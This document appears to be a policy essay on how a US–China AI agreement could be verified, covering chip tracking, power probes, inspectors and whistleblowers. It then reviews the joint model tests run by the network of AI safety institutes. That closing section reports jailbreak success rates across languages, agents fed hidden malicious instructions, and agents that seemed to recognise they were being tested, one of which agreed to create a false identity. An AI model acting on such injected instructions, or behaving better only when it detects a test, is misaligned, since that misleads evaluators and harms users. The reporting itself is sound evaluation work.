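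Nvidia already has some of the technology. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that the company had built software that uses its confidential computing features to indicate which country a chip is in. The Decoder explained that the software measures network delay. Nvidia announced a monitoring product called Fleet Intelligence the same month and confirmed that it could indicate a chip's country. Customers choose whether to install the software, so an owner who wants to avoid monitoring can leave it off.

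In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could implement chip tracking. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Fleet Intelligence makes that account more plausible, at least for identifying the country a chip is in.

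Foster wants to go further next year and require a valid licence before an advanced chip can connect. This could set back an international agreement, because a licence check could let Washington stop other countries' data centres, whereas a location check only gives it information. China would be unlikely to accept this for its own chips, and Malaysia or the UAE might hesitate too.

Nvidia's tool and the House bill serve American export controls, and neither gives China or an international secretariat any right to the results. A regime could reuse the technique if the landmark servers belonged to both sides or to a body that both accepted. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper by the vendor GeoComply, offers the company's own delay-based service. GeoComply does not make chips, so someone other than Nvidia could measure the delays, although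 the chip's signed identity would still depend on Nvidia.

### Could off-chip devices replace the vendor?

If a regime could verify everything with its own devices, it would not need to trust Nvidia or Huawei. A probe that measures electrical current needs no firmware, so inspectors could attach one to a power cable even if the vendor refused to cooperate, and a host government could order operators to install one. The 2026 measurements make it a serious possibility that such probes could distinguish training from inference at a known site.

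Other devices need more help from the vendor. Inspectors can tap ordinary network cables, but the fastest links between AI chips often use the vendor's own technology, and the strongest taps require changes to the surrounding hardware. A new generation of chips may also have different power patterns or connections. If the vendor supplied specifications and early samples, engineers could adapt their devices before the chips arrived in large numbers. Otherwise, they would need months to adapt them after each release.

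Recomputation also requires trusted copies of the chips under inspection, or a proven way to compare results across different types of chip. A Verifier can buy Nvidia chips from many sellers, but it would have more trouble getting Google's latest TPUs without Google's help, or enough Huawei chips without China's. Companies that make chips for themselves could therefore be harder to replace than the largest vendor on the open market.

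Off-chip devices do not help with chips whose location is unknown, and checking a chip's location remotely requires the vendor's cooperation. Without it, the regime has to rely on the inventory and inspections, both of which have margins of error.

For declared sites, an uncooperative vendor would make verification slower and less precise, but probably not impossible if the Parties accept a fairly high training limit. The operator and the host state would matter more, because they would have to admit the devices and protect them for years. The Parties would also need a manufacturer whose devices both trusted. Using the devices to monitor Huawei's chips would spare the United States from relying on Huawei's keys. But the 2026 power measurements all used Nvidia hardware, so engineers would have to repeat them on Chinese chips, ideally in China with Chinese colleagues, before either government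 could rely on the results.

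## Inspectors and the technical body that sends them

People must install and check sensors and seals and report the results, and both governments must believe those people. An agreement could use officials of the rival state, staff of an international secretariat, nationals of third states, or private assessors like those who already work inside some AI companies. Each choice involves different risks of bias, incompetence and spying.

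### Why proof of compliance also exposes secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is costly, because inspections can reveal too much. A state can ease fears of secret cheating by letting the other side inspect, but inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help their own side in a war. A workable agreement therefore has to make cheating likely to be detected without giving the inspecting side too great a military advantage. Harack and colleagues call this trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

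Coe and Vaynman express the need for detection as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, an agreement without inspectors can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or war. G is how much better off the cheat would be if it succeeded than if the agreement collapsed. k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

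Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and the discount is negligible. The right side is then 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so τ, the chance of detection, must be at least one in three. If satellites and spies give only a one-in-ten chance, the agreement needs inspectors. But inspectors may learn things that tempt their own government to break the deal. If no level of access avoids this while still catching cheats, no agreement is possible.

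Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though it had no weapons programme left to hide. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of one, and the misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

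The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how negotiators can make inspections more acceptable to both sides. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed close monitoring of a single production site, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide its incompetence. Both governments accepted that some violations might escape notice.

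An AI inspector could learn how a developer trains its models, who its customers are and where a data centre is vulnerable to attack. A power sensor that reports only whether a chip is training would expose much less. But Daley warns that better AI analysis improves detection and also increases what he calls collateral inference. For example, a power record that now shows only that a site is training might one day let an analyst estimate the model's size and completion date. Each side would then want to share less, and domestic opponents could use the remaining doubt to demand more access to the other side.

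### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks had run into the same difficulty by 1960. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections that August, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its proposal, objecting that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

In a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, Khrushchev gave up his absolute opposition to inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* explains that the Soviet Union would still permit no more than two or three. The United States lowered its demand to seven in February 1963, and neither side compromised further.

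Suppose that instruments recorded ten equally suspicious tremors in a year and that one was a nuclear test. Three inspections would have a 30% chance of reaching the right place, and seven would have a 70% chance. But each additional visit would take foreigners to another part of the Soviet Union, possibly near military sites. If better instruments had cut the list to three tremors, Khrushchev's offer of three inspections would have been enough to check them all. Negotiators of AI agreements can likewise reduce the number of inspections they need by finding better ways to pick the sites.

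On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would permit no inspections and withdrew his earlier offer. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the negotiators saw no use in arguing. They replied that their governments preferred a complete ban on nuclear tests but would accept a ban without inspections on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty was ready for initialling ten days later. For AI, the equivalent might be an agreement covering only very large training runs, which satellites have a good chance of detecting.

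### Inspectors from the rival state

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe how 30 Americans lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah. Neither group could walk around inside the plant it monitored.

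Each government chose its own inspectors. The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an inspector as someone one of the Parties has designated and put on its list. The treaty also gave each side a quota of short-notice inspections, starting at 20 a year, that needed no one else's approval.

The inspected side could object to individual inspectors, but later treaties limited the grounds. Under an annex to the 2010 New START treaty, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a government that had accepted an inspector could later have him removed only if he faced criminal charges on its territory, had a criminal conviction, had been expelled by that government or had broken the inspection rules. It could not remove an inspector merely for doing the job well.

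Other rules controlled what inspectors could see. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, whose inspection rules appear in British law as *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), allowed the inspected state to shroud sensitive items. Inspectors could take measurements to resolve doubts. They could also take photographs, but needed permission to do so at sensitive points. Similarly, a data centre operator might cover screens and cabling while inspectors checked serial numbers and sensors.

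Inspectors from a rival country have a strong motive to search thoroughly for cheating, and their government can send its best engineers. They are also the inspectors most likely to take secrets back to their government. That government would trust their reports, but the accused country could dismiss a finding as propaganda, and other countries would have to decide whom to believe.

Staffing could also become a problem. Epoch AI's database covers 86 large AI sites, which together hold less than half of the world's compute. Posting thirty resident inspectors at each would take 2,580 people for one side alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, which may be a more realistic model. At that level, the 86 sites would need 172 inspectors, and instruments would have to do the continuous monitoring.

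### International secretariats

The two parties to a bilateral treaty usually inspect each other directly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. States used their own inspectors in 95% of the bilateral cases. Institutional inspectors appeared in 4.9% of the bilateral cases and 47.4% of the multilateral ones. A large group of countries would struggle to organise hundreds of mutual inspections. An accused state also has more trouble dismissing findings as political when they come from a secretariat rather than another state.

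The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Its Director General proposes inspectors to each state, which can refuse individuals. In 2023 Iran barred several experienced inspectors it had previously accepted, who made up about a third of the core group working there. The agency could send others, but they knew less about Iranian plants. An AI secretariat would be more vulnerable to this tactic because it would have fewer qualified inspectors.

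The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors. A member state can object to inspectors on the organisation's list, but it cannot remove anyone from an inspection team after receiving notice of the inspection. This rule would suit AI inspections, since a dispute over names could otherwise delay a short-notice visit for longer than a training run takes.

The test-ban organisation, the CTBTO, relies mainly on instruments. It sends data from 337 monitoring facilities to all participating states, which judge for themselves whether a tremor was a nuclear test. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and each would need 30 votes from a council of 51 states. Nationals of the accused and accusing states could not join the inspection team. In an American–Chinese dispute over AI, the same rule would exclude most of the people who know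 how to train a frontier model.

Governments can share raw seismic data because it contains few secrets. An AI secretariat would probably have to analyse the records of a company's training runs itself and send governments only the conclusions, because those records contain many secrets. Governments would then have to trust the secretariat's analysts as well as the instruments that collect the data.

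The IAEA compares three kinds of information so that it depends less on any one source: what states declare, what the agency collects through inspections and other fieldwork, and everything else, including news reports and tips from other governments (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Its staff use all three to evaluate each country's nuclear programme about once a year. Software adds public material to a database twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each entry by hand.

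Krawec examined 24 of the agency's tools and thinks that researchers could soon build a similar public database for AI without permission from any government or developer. She thinks a confidential hardware inventory is unlikely for now, because it would need a central body with the power to demand one. A secretariat could therefore start with a group of trained analysts before it had any right to enter a data centre.

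Recruiting inspectors would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000–3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. A hundred inspectors on the companies' pay would cost $50–300 million a year. The upper figure would buy a cluster of about 10,000 H100s at 2025 prices, so governments could afford it, but they might find it harder to justify paying an inspector many times more than the head of the organisation. The OPCW also makes its staff leave after seven years, which causes it to lose expertise, and such a rule would be even more damaging in AI.

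Not every inspector needs to have trained a frontier model. Counting chips and checking seals require careful technicians, while a smaller group of specialists could examine disputed workloads. Inspection methods would need constant revision, however. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6–24 months, whereas chemical inspectors still largely use protocols from 1997.

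A secretariat may also leak. IAEA staff have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for breaking it, according to Scher and colleagues. But a foreign intelligence service can steal information without recruiting anyone on the staff. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car outside its headquarters. Coe and Vaynman think a third-party monitor could in principle remove the trade-off between proof and secrecy. But both sides have to trust the monitor to report any cheating it finds and to keep the other side's spies out.

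### Who appoints, who sees the data and who declares a breach

The United States and China would jointly control Daley's secretariat. They would agree in advance on what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Daley does not specify who would decide whether a breach had occurred.

Under the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council would decide policy, pay for the organisation and appoint its Director-General for four years, renewable once. The Council would at first consist only of the United States and China. The Director-General would run the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's technical secretariat, and could lower a training threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

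Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China keep their own verification programmes, because they do not expect either country to rely entirely on a shared body. The Technical Body would have to give both governments everything it received or produced, without filtering. Inspectors on a challenge inspection, however, could pass on only what was relevant to the agreement. Protecting secrets would therefore depend on the inspectors, since anything that reached the Technical Body would also reach Washington and Beijing.

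Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, in writing and on site, after a review of its code and data. They could not take storage devices away, but they could remember what they read. That might be tolerable because the draft bans larger runs and allows only approved training methods in this range. Under Daley's agreement, both countries would still be competing to build larger models, and the same review would expose some of their companies' most valuable secrets. His secretariat would therefore need to collect much less information.

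| Arrangement | Who appoints inspectors or their chief | Who sees the raw data | Who declares a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Each government chooses its own inspectors | Each government | Each government for itself |
| IAEA | Director General proposes inspectors; the inspected state can refuse individuals | Agency staff | Board of Governors, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council |
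| Daley's secretariat | The two governments, through joint control | Secretariat, within narrow limits | Left open, though the governments define a significant breach in advance |
| MIRI draft | Executive Council appoints the Director-General; both states concerned approve a challenge team | Technical Body, United States and China | Executive Council, by consensus |

The Executive Council's serious weakness is that it must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, for example in Nevada or Inner Mongolia. Either government could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The other could still reach its own conclusion and act on it, but the joint body would have failed when both sides most needed it.

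The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for large organisations. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. That rule cannot work in a council of two, because nobody would be left to vote. The INF quota would suit an American–Chinese agreement better, since each side would have the right to a fixed number of inspections a year. The MIRI draft already caps inspections at 20 a year on each Party's territory, and the Parties could agree that nobody can veto some of these.

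Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. They observe that challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power protects the violator. The trigger would have to combine several kinds of evidence, because the facility power meters described earlier could raise too many false alarms on their own. If each meter produced about three a day, 86 sites would have roughly 250 a day.

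A formal decision can also take too long. The IAEA's Director General reported in June 2003 that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities, but the agency's Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. Under the MIRI draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and it must admit a challenge inspection team within 24 hours of the Council's decision. This timetable could work for a limit of 10^26 FLOP. The 140,000 H100-equivalents that the first part of the Abu Dhabi site could power would need three weeks to reach that limit, but only two days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

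Separating the technical finding from the political decision would help. The secretariat could report that 2,000 chips were missing or that a recomputed workload did not match, and publish its level of confidence. Governments would then decide whether this was a breach and how to respond. Neither government could suppress the finding by outvoting or vetoing the inspectors, and the inspectors would not have to decide whether to provoke an international crisis.

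### States without frontier developers

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues for Australia as a contributor to verification. A country with frontier developers might go easy on its own companies or use an inspection to spy on their competitors. Australia has no developers close to the frontier, so it has less reason to do either.

Australia also has relevant experience. In 1996 it took the nuclear test-ban treaty to the UN General Assembly after a single state had blocked it in negotiations. It hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country, and has an office in Canberra that oversees nuclear and chemical safeguards. With 160 data centres and 90 more in development, it could also test monitoring equipment under working conditions.

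The Lowy Institute admits that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to see Australia as equally neutral, because it is an American ally. China would have reason to worry that Australian inspectors would sympathize with the United States, and that even an honest inspector's report might end up in Washington, because Australia and the United States share intelligence closely. Australia's government has also signed a memorandum with Anthropic on joint safety evaluations, which gives it a working relationship with one of the companies that China would want inspected.

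Hiring skilled staff is also a concern. Australia's AI safety institute has 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years. One year's funding would pay for around ten engineers at the bottom of the frontier companies' pay range, with nothing left for equipment. The institute has no explicit role in verification, and the safeguards office has no remit for AI. The Lowy Institute wants the government to fund a research programme that brings the two together.

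Having no frontier developers is a useful qualification, but it does not make a country neutral. The UAE depends on American chips and has promised to cut its AI ties with China. Other candidates may depend on Chinese investment. Few countries have both the necessary skills and no strong reason to please the United States or China.

Negotiators could instead balance inspectors trusted by one side with inspectors trusted by the other. The 1953 Korean armistice set up a supervisory commission this way. One side chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the other chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The members often split along the same lines as the sides that had chosen them, and the commission's inspections of ports and airfields ended in 1956. An AI secretariat could recruit Australians and Brazilians, for example, but should not require them to agree before it reports what they found. The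 inspectors could sign the same chip count and measurements, and attach separate opinions where they disagreed.

Third-state inspectors would be most useful for work that needs little access to secrets, such as checking seals, counting chips and inspecting sensors for tampering. If both rivals could examine the equipment and watch the inspection, they would not have to rely on Australian neutrality alone. Australia could also develop and test devices whose designs engineers from both sides could study.

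### Private assessors inside AI companies

Private assessors already have closer access to frontier developers than any international inspectorate does. By late 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had embedded assessors too. These arrangements limit what the assessors can examine and publish.

When a company can withhold part of the evidence, readers have to trust the assessor's conclusion. The Chinese government would have to rely on an American organisation's account of an American company, with no way to check it, and the US government would have the same problem with a Chinese assessor's report on a Chinese developer. A company may have good reason to withhold details that would help its competitors, but an agreement between rivals would have to let someone the other side trusts see them.

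The scope of an assessor's access matters as much as publication. An assessor with permission to study one model may have no right to ask what is running on the company's other clusters, or to enter a cloud provider's data centre. Regulators' bank examiners have legal powers, whereas private assessors work by agreement with the companies. A state that wanted to use private assessors for verification would have to guarantee their access by law, protect them from dismissal for reporting unwelcome findings, and let a secretariat examine their records.

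Private assessors would probably serve an agreement best as a domestic layer of checking. They could help a developer prepare accurate declarations and investigate discrepancies quickly, while the secretariat audited a sample of their work. If one small organisation worked at several companies, it could make the same mistake at each, and the secretariat should plan for that.

| Inspector | Independence | Skill | Secrets at risk | Would both sides believe the result? |
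|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state's official | Independent of the inspected side, loyal to its competitor | High, if the government sends its experts | Most | The sending government would; the accused could reject it |
| Secretariat employee | Good, if neither rival controls appointments and findings | Uneven at current pay | Fewer, if the secretariat keeps data secure | Probably, for routine findings |
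| National of a third state | Depends on alliances and economic ties | Usually limited at the frontier | Fewer, unless an ally receives them | Yes, if both accept the country |
| Private assessor | Depends on contracts and legal protection | High | Many, though contracts limit disclosure | Unlikely without outside checks |

A mixed arrangement looks most workable for Daley's agreement. Secretariat staff, many of them from third states, could do the routine inspections. A small number of American and Chinese specialists could help choose which chips and workloads to sample, check the instruments and observe each other's inspections, without copying company data. This would expose more information than using a purely international team, but it would give each government direct evidence that the inspection was genuine.

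### Interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors can ask staff about activities that leave little physical evidence. An engineer may know that a cluster switched from serving customers to training models in March, or that colleagues left to work on an unnamed project. Inspectors can compare several people's accounts with the declaration and use them to decide which records or buildings to check next. But a rehearsed answer proves little, and staff in one part of a company may know nothing about a secret project in another.

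The group of staff to interview is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to frontier development. Their draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors in selected organisations, mainly to enforce its ban on certain research. Daley's agreement permits that research, so interviewers could ask only about where training took place, how large it was and whether the company had declared it. A rival's official who could ask about anything would be well placed to collect trade secrets or recruit an agent.

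Researchers also need to feel free to answer. The MIRI draft would allow the researcher's home state to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewer, but the presence of a government official could itself intimidate the researcher. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private and take them abroad with their families, but many scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder. They may have feared that their government would otherwise suspect them of saying too much. A secretariat interviewer from a third state and a lawyer chosen by the researcher might protect both the researcher and the company's secrets better than a government minder.

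Whistleblowers can report a violation without being interviewed. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it during the year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If fear of punishment reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 18%. A government planning a violation would also choose people it trusted and tell as few as possible, so the real chances could be lower. Legal protection could still make detection much more likely.

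Existing laws mostly protect people who report to their own authorities. American federal law protects an employee who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer in order to report a suspected legal violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some staff of frontier AI developers who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities, or inside the company. Neither law clearly protects someone who reports to an international secretariat. The risk may be greater in China, where the government widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security. An engineer there who told foreigners about an undeclared cluster could be prosecuted for espionage.

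Scher and colleagues found no explicit protection for informants in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA safeguards system. Their draft AI agreement would protect informants by banning dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation, and by cancelling confidentiality agreements that prevented reporting. The protection would extend to contractors, suppliers, public officials and relatives, and retaliation would violate the agreement. The secretariat would run a secure channel that accepted anonymous reports. Each Party would have to write these protections into its own law, including exceptions to its rules on trade secrets, exports and espionage.

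Even good laws may not protect somebody whose own government is the violator. The MIRI draft therefore requires Parties to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. The 1951 Refugee Convention covers people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but Scher and colleagues think states may need to amend or supplement it so that AI whistleblowers qualify. Asylum also helps only those who can leave, and leaving may not keep them safe. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

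Paying informants could encourage more reports, but governments may object that a rival is paying their citizens to betray them. Rewards would also attract false claims, and an intelligence service could plant a story to get inspectors into a sensitive building. The secretariat would need to check each report against chip records, power data or other testimony before requesting an inspection. It would also have to hide which details came from the informant, since a request to visit a specific hall on a specific day could identify the only person who knew about it.

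Host states would need to give workers the same protections as the Parties do. A technician in Malaysia or the UAE may depend on an employer for the right to live there, so dismissal could quickly lead to deportation. An agreement that protected only American and Chinese citizens at home would leave out many of the people who install, move and repair the chips.

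## The international network of AI safety institutes

Inspectors can find out where a training run took place and roughly how large it was, but most could not judge whether the finished model is dangerous. If the Parties to Daley's agreement added a safety test, AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models, would be most likely to run it. Nine countries and the European Union (EU) have linked their institutes in a network, whose members have published three joint testing exercises.

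### From Seoul in 2024 to Seoul in 2026

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All of them except Kenya had signed the Seoul statement, as had Germany and Italy, which did not join the Network.

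In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Earlier that year, the British and American institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the new focus as the science of measuring AI, names the United Kingdom as coordinator, and stresses that people need to trust AI before they will adopt it.

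A verification regime would need agreed methods of measurement, so the new focus is useful. But advice written to help companies choose a model that does its job well may not be much use to a Verifier, who wants to know whether a model can do something forbidden.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agree, for example, that testers should decide in advance what they are testing for, report how uncertain their results are and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They had not settled how much to publish when the details could help someone misuse a model, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone.

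The Network's latest meeting was in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the meeting coincided with the completion of the Network's first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That document covers ready-made tests that software can score. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. An agreement on dangerous abilities would rely heavily on all of these. The members plan to work on testing agents next.

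### Three joint exercises

| Exercise | Institutes that ran models | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public tests, one of them in 14 languages |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia in one language each | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Two unnamed models, plus others in the variations | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
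| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | United Kingdom, EU, Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks, usually ten attempts at each |

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise by the whole Network. Some members also work in pairs. Singapore AISI describes a joint evaluation with its South Korean counterpart that tested whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks.

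### Why three laboratories got three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They chose well-known tests that the model was likely to pass easily, because they wanted to learn how to test together. Their technical staff met weekly and used two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect.

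On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first got a score of 89.9%, the United Kingdom 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. Chance cannot explain the difference. The standard error of a score p on a test with n questions is about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Singapore's and the United States' scores on GSM8K differed by 6.5 percentage points, while the standard error for a score of 96.4% on its 1,319 test questions is half a point. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's output and how long the model's reasoning could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

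If an agreement had banned the release of any model that scored above 92%, Llama would have been allowed under Singapore's first result and banned under the other two institutes' results. The institutes could resolve the difference because each was willing to show the others its code and records, which rival governments might not be willing to do.

The second test, SQuAD2.0, asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer. The teams deliberately prompted the model differently. The Americans told it to reason step by step, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and scored 82.7 out of 100. Singapore gave basic instructions with four worked examples and scored 77.5. The British gave basic instructions without examples and scored 73.3.

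This time the scores differed because the teams had put different amounts of effort into getting good answers from the model, not because of an error. The members concluded that a range of scores described the model better than any single score. An agreement would therefore have to specify how much effort testers must make, because a government that wanted its own company's model to pass could otherwise try less.

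Only the American institute ran the third test, which covered 14 languages. Llama did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written all its worked examples in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in the other languages. The next exercise brought in native speakers.

### Ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes checked whether models' safeguards work outside English. They tested the models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, though some languages got only part of the set.

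Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the participating institutes checked its decisions in the languages they knew. These reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results were slightly worse in most languages than in English, and were weakest on jailbreaking.

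Japan also ran the models itself. In its tests, jailbreaks written in Japanese succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time, compared with 26.3% for those in English. Against the other model, the success rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. A body that tested only in English would have missed much of the first model's weakness.

The automatic judge made a different kind of mistake, which was to pass answers that Japanese reviewers found unacceptable. The reviewers found 81 such answers among 400 from one model, and the judge had passed 40 of them. It had also passed 19 of the 30 unacceptable answers from the other model. The answers it wrongly passed often began with a warning and then gave harmful details. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted, so its rejections were reliable. A Verifier could use such a judge to find some violations quickly, but people would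 still have to read the answers that it passed.

French and English human reviewers also sometimes disagreed about whether similar answers were detailed enough to be useful to a wrongdoer. Canada's reviewers noticed that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there. Parties to an agreement would have to agree on definitions that settle such differences before the test, since better software would not remove them.

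Most languages also had few reviewers, and the results came from a single run, though repeated trials in English and Japanese had been reasonably consistent. The reviewers could see the automatic judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them. The Japanese team recommended hiding these verdicts, and in the next exercise Singapore kept the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet.

### Agents

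In July 2025 the Network published a two-part exercise on AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or an email account to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity.

In the Singaporean strand, some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or requests that a careless agent could carry out unsafely. The tools were simulated. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of the two main models behaved acceptably in an average of 46% of tasks, ranging from 33% to 57% across the nine languages. The smaller model averaged 23%.

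These scores are much lower than those for conversation, but they overstate the danger. Agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, and mistakes like these could count as failures even when nothing harmful happened. The samples were also small enough that many of the differences between languages may be due to chance. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way.

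Automatic judges did worse than before. One disagreed with human reviewers in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%, depending on the language, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One agreed to create a false identity and apply for an American social security number, while saying that such simulations should be used responsibly. If a model can recognise a test, its behaviour in that test is weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

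France and South Korea tried variations. France used another model and simplified the judge's instructions. South Korea varied temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. It ran each of 11 values five times and found no significant effect on safety. Larger models usually passed more often than smaller ones, with one exception that the institutes could not explain.

For the cybersecurity strand, the British, European and Australian institutes first ran the same baseline and then changed one setting at a time. They gave two models 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from a test named Cybench and 79 easier ones from InterCode, with ten attempts at each puzzle, or 1,190 attempts per model. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that its AI Office, which represents the EU in the Network, was one of the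 three institutes.

The choice of puzzles affected the success rate more than anything else. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made little difference. Doubling the text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. A higher temperature hurt one model but not the other. Seah and colleagues say the affected model was Model E, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, says it was Model F.

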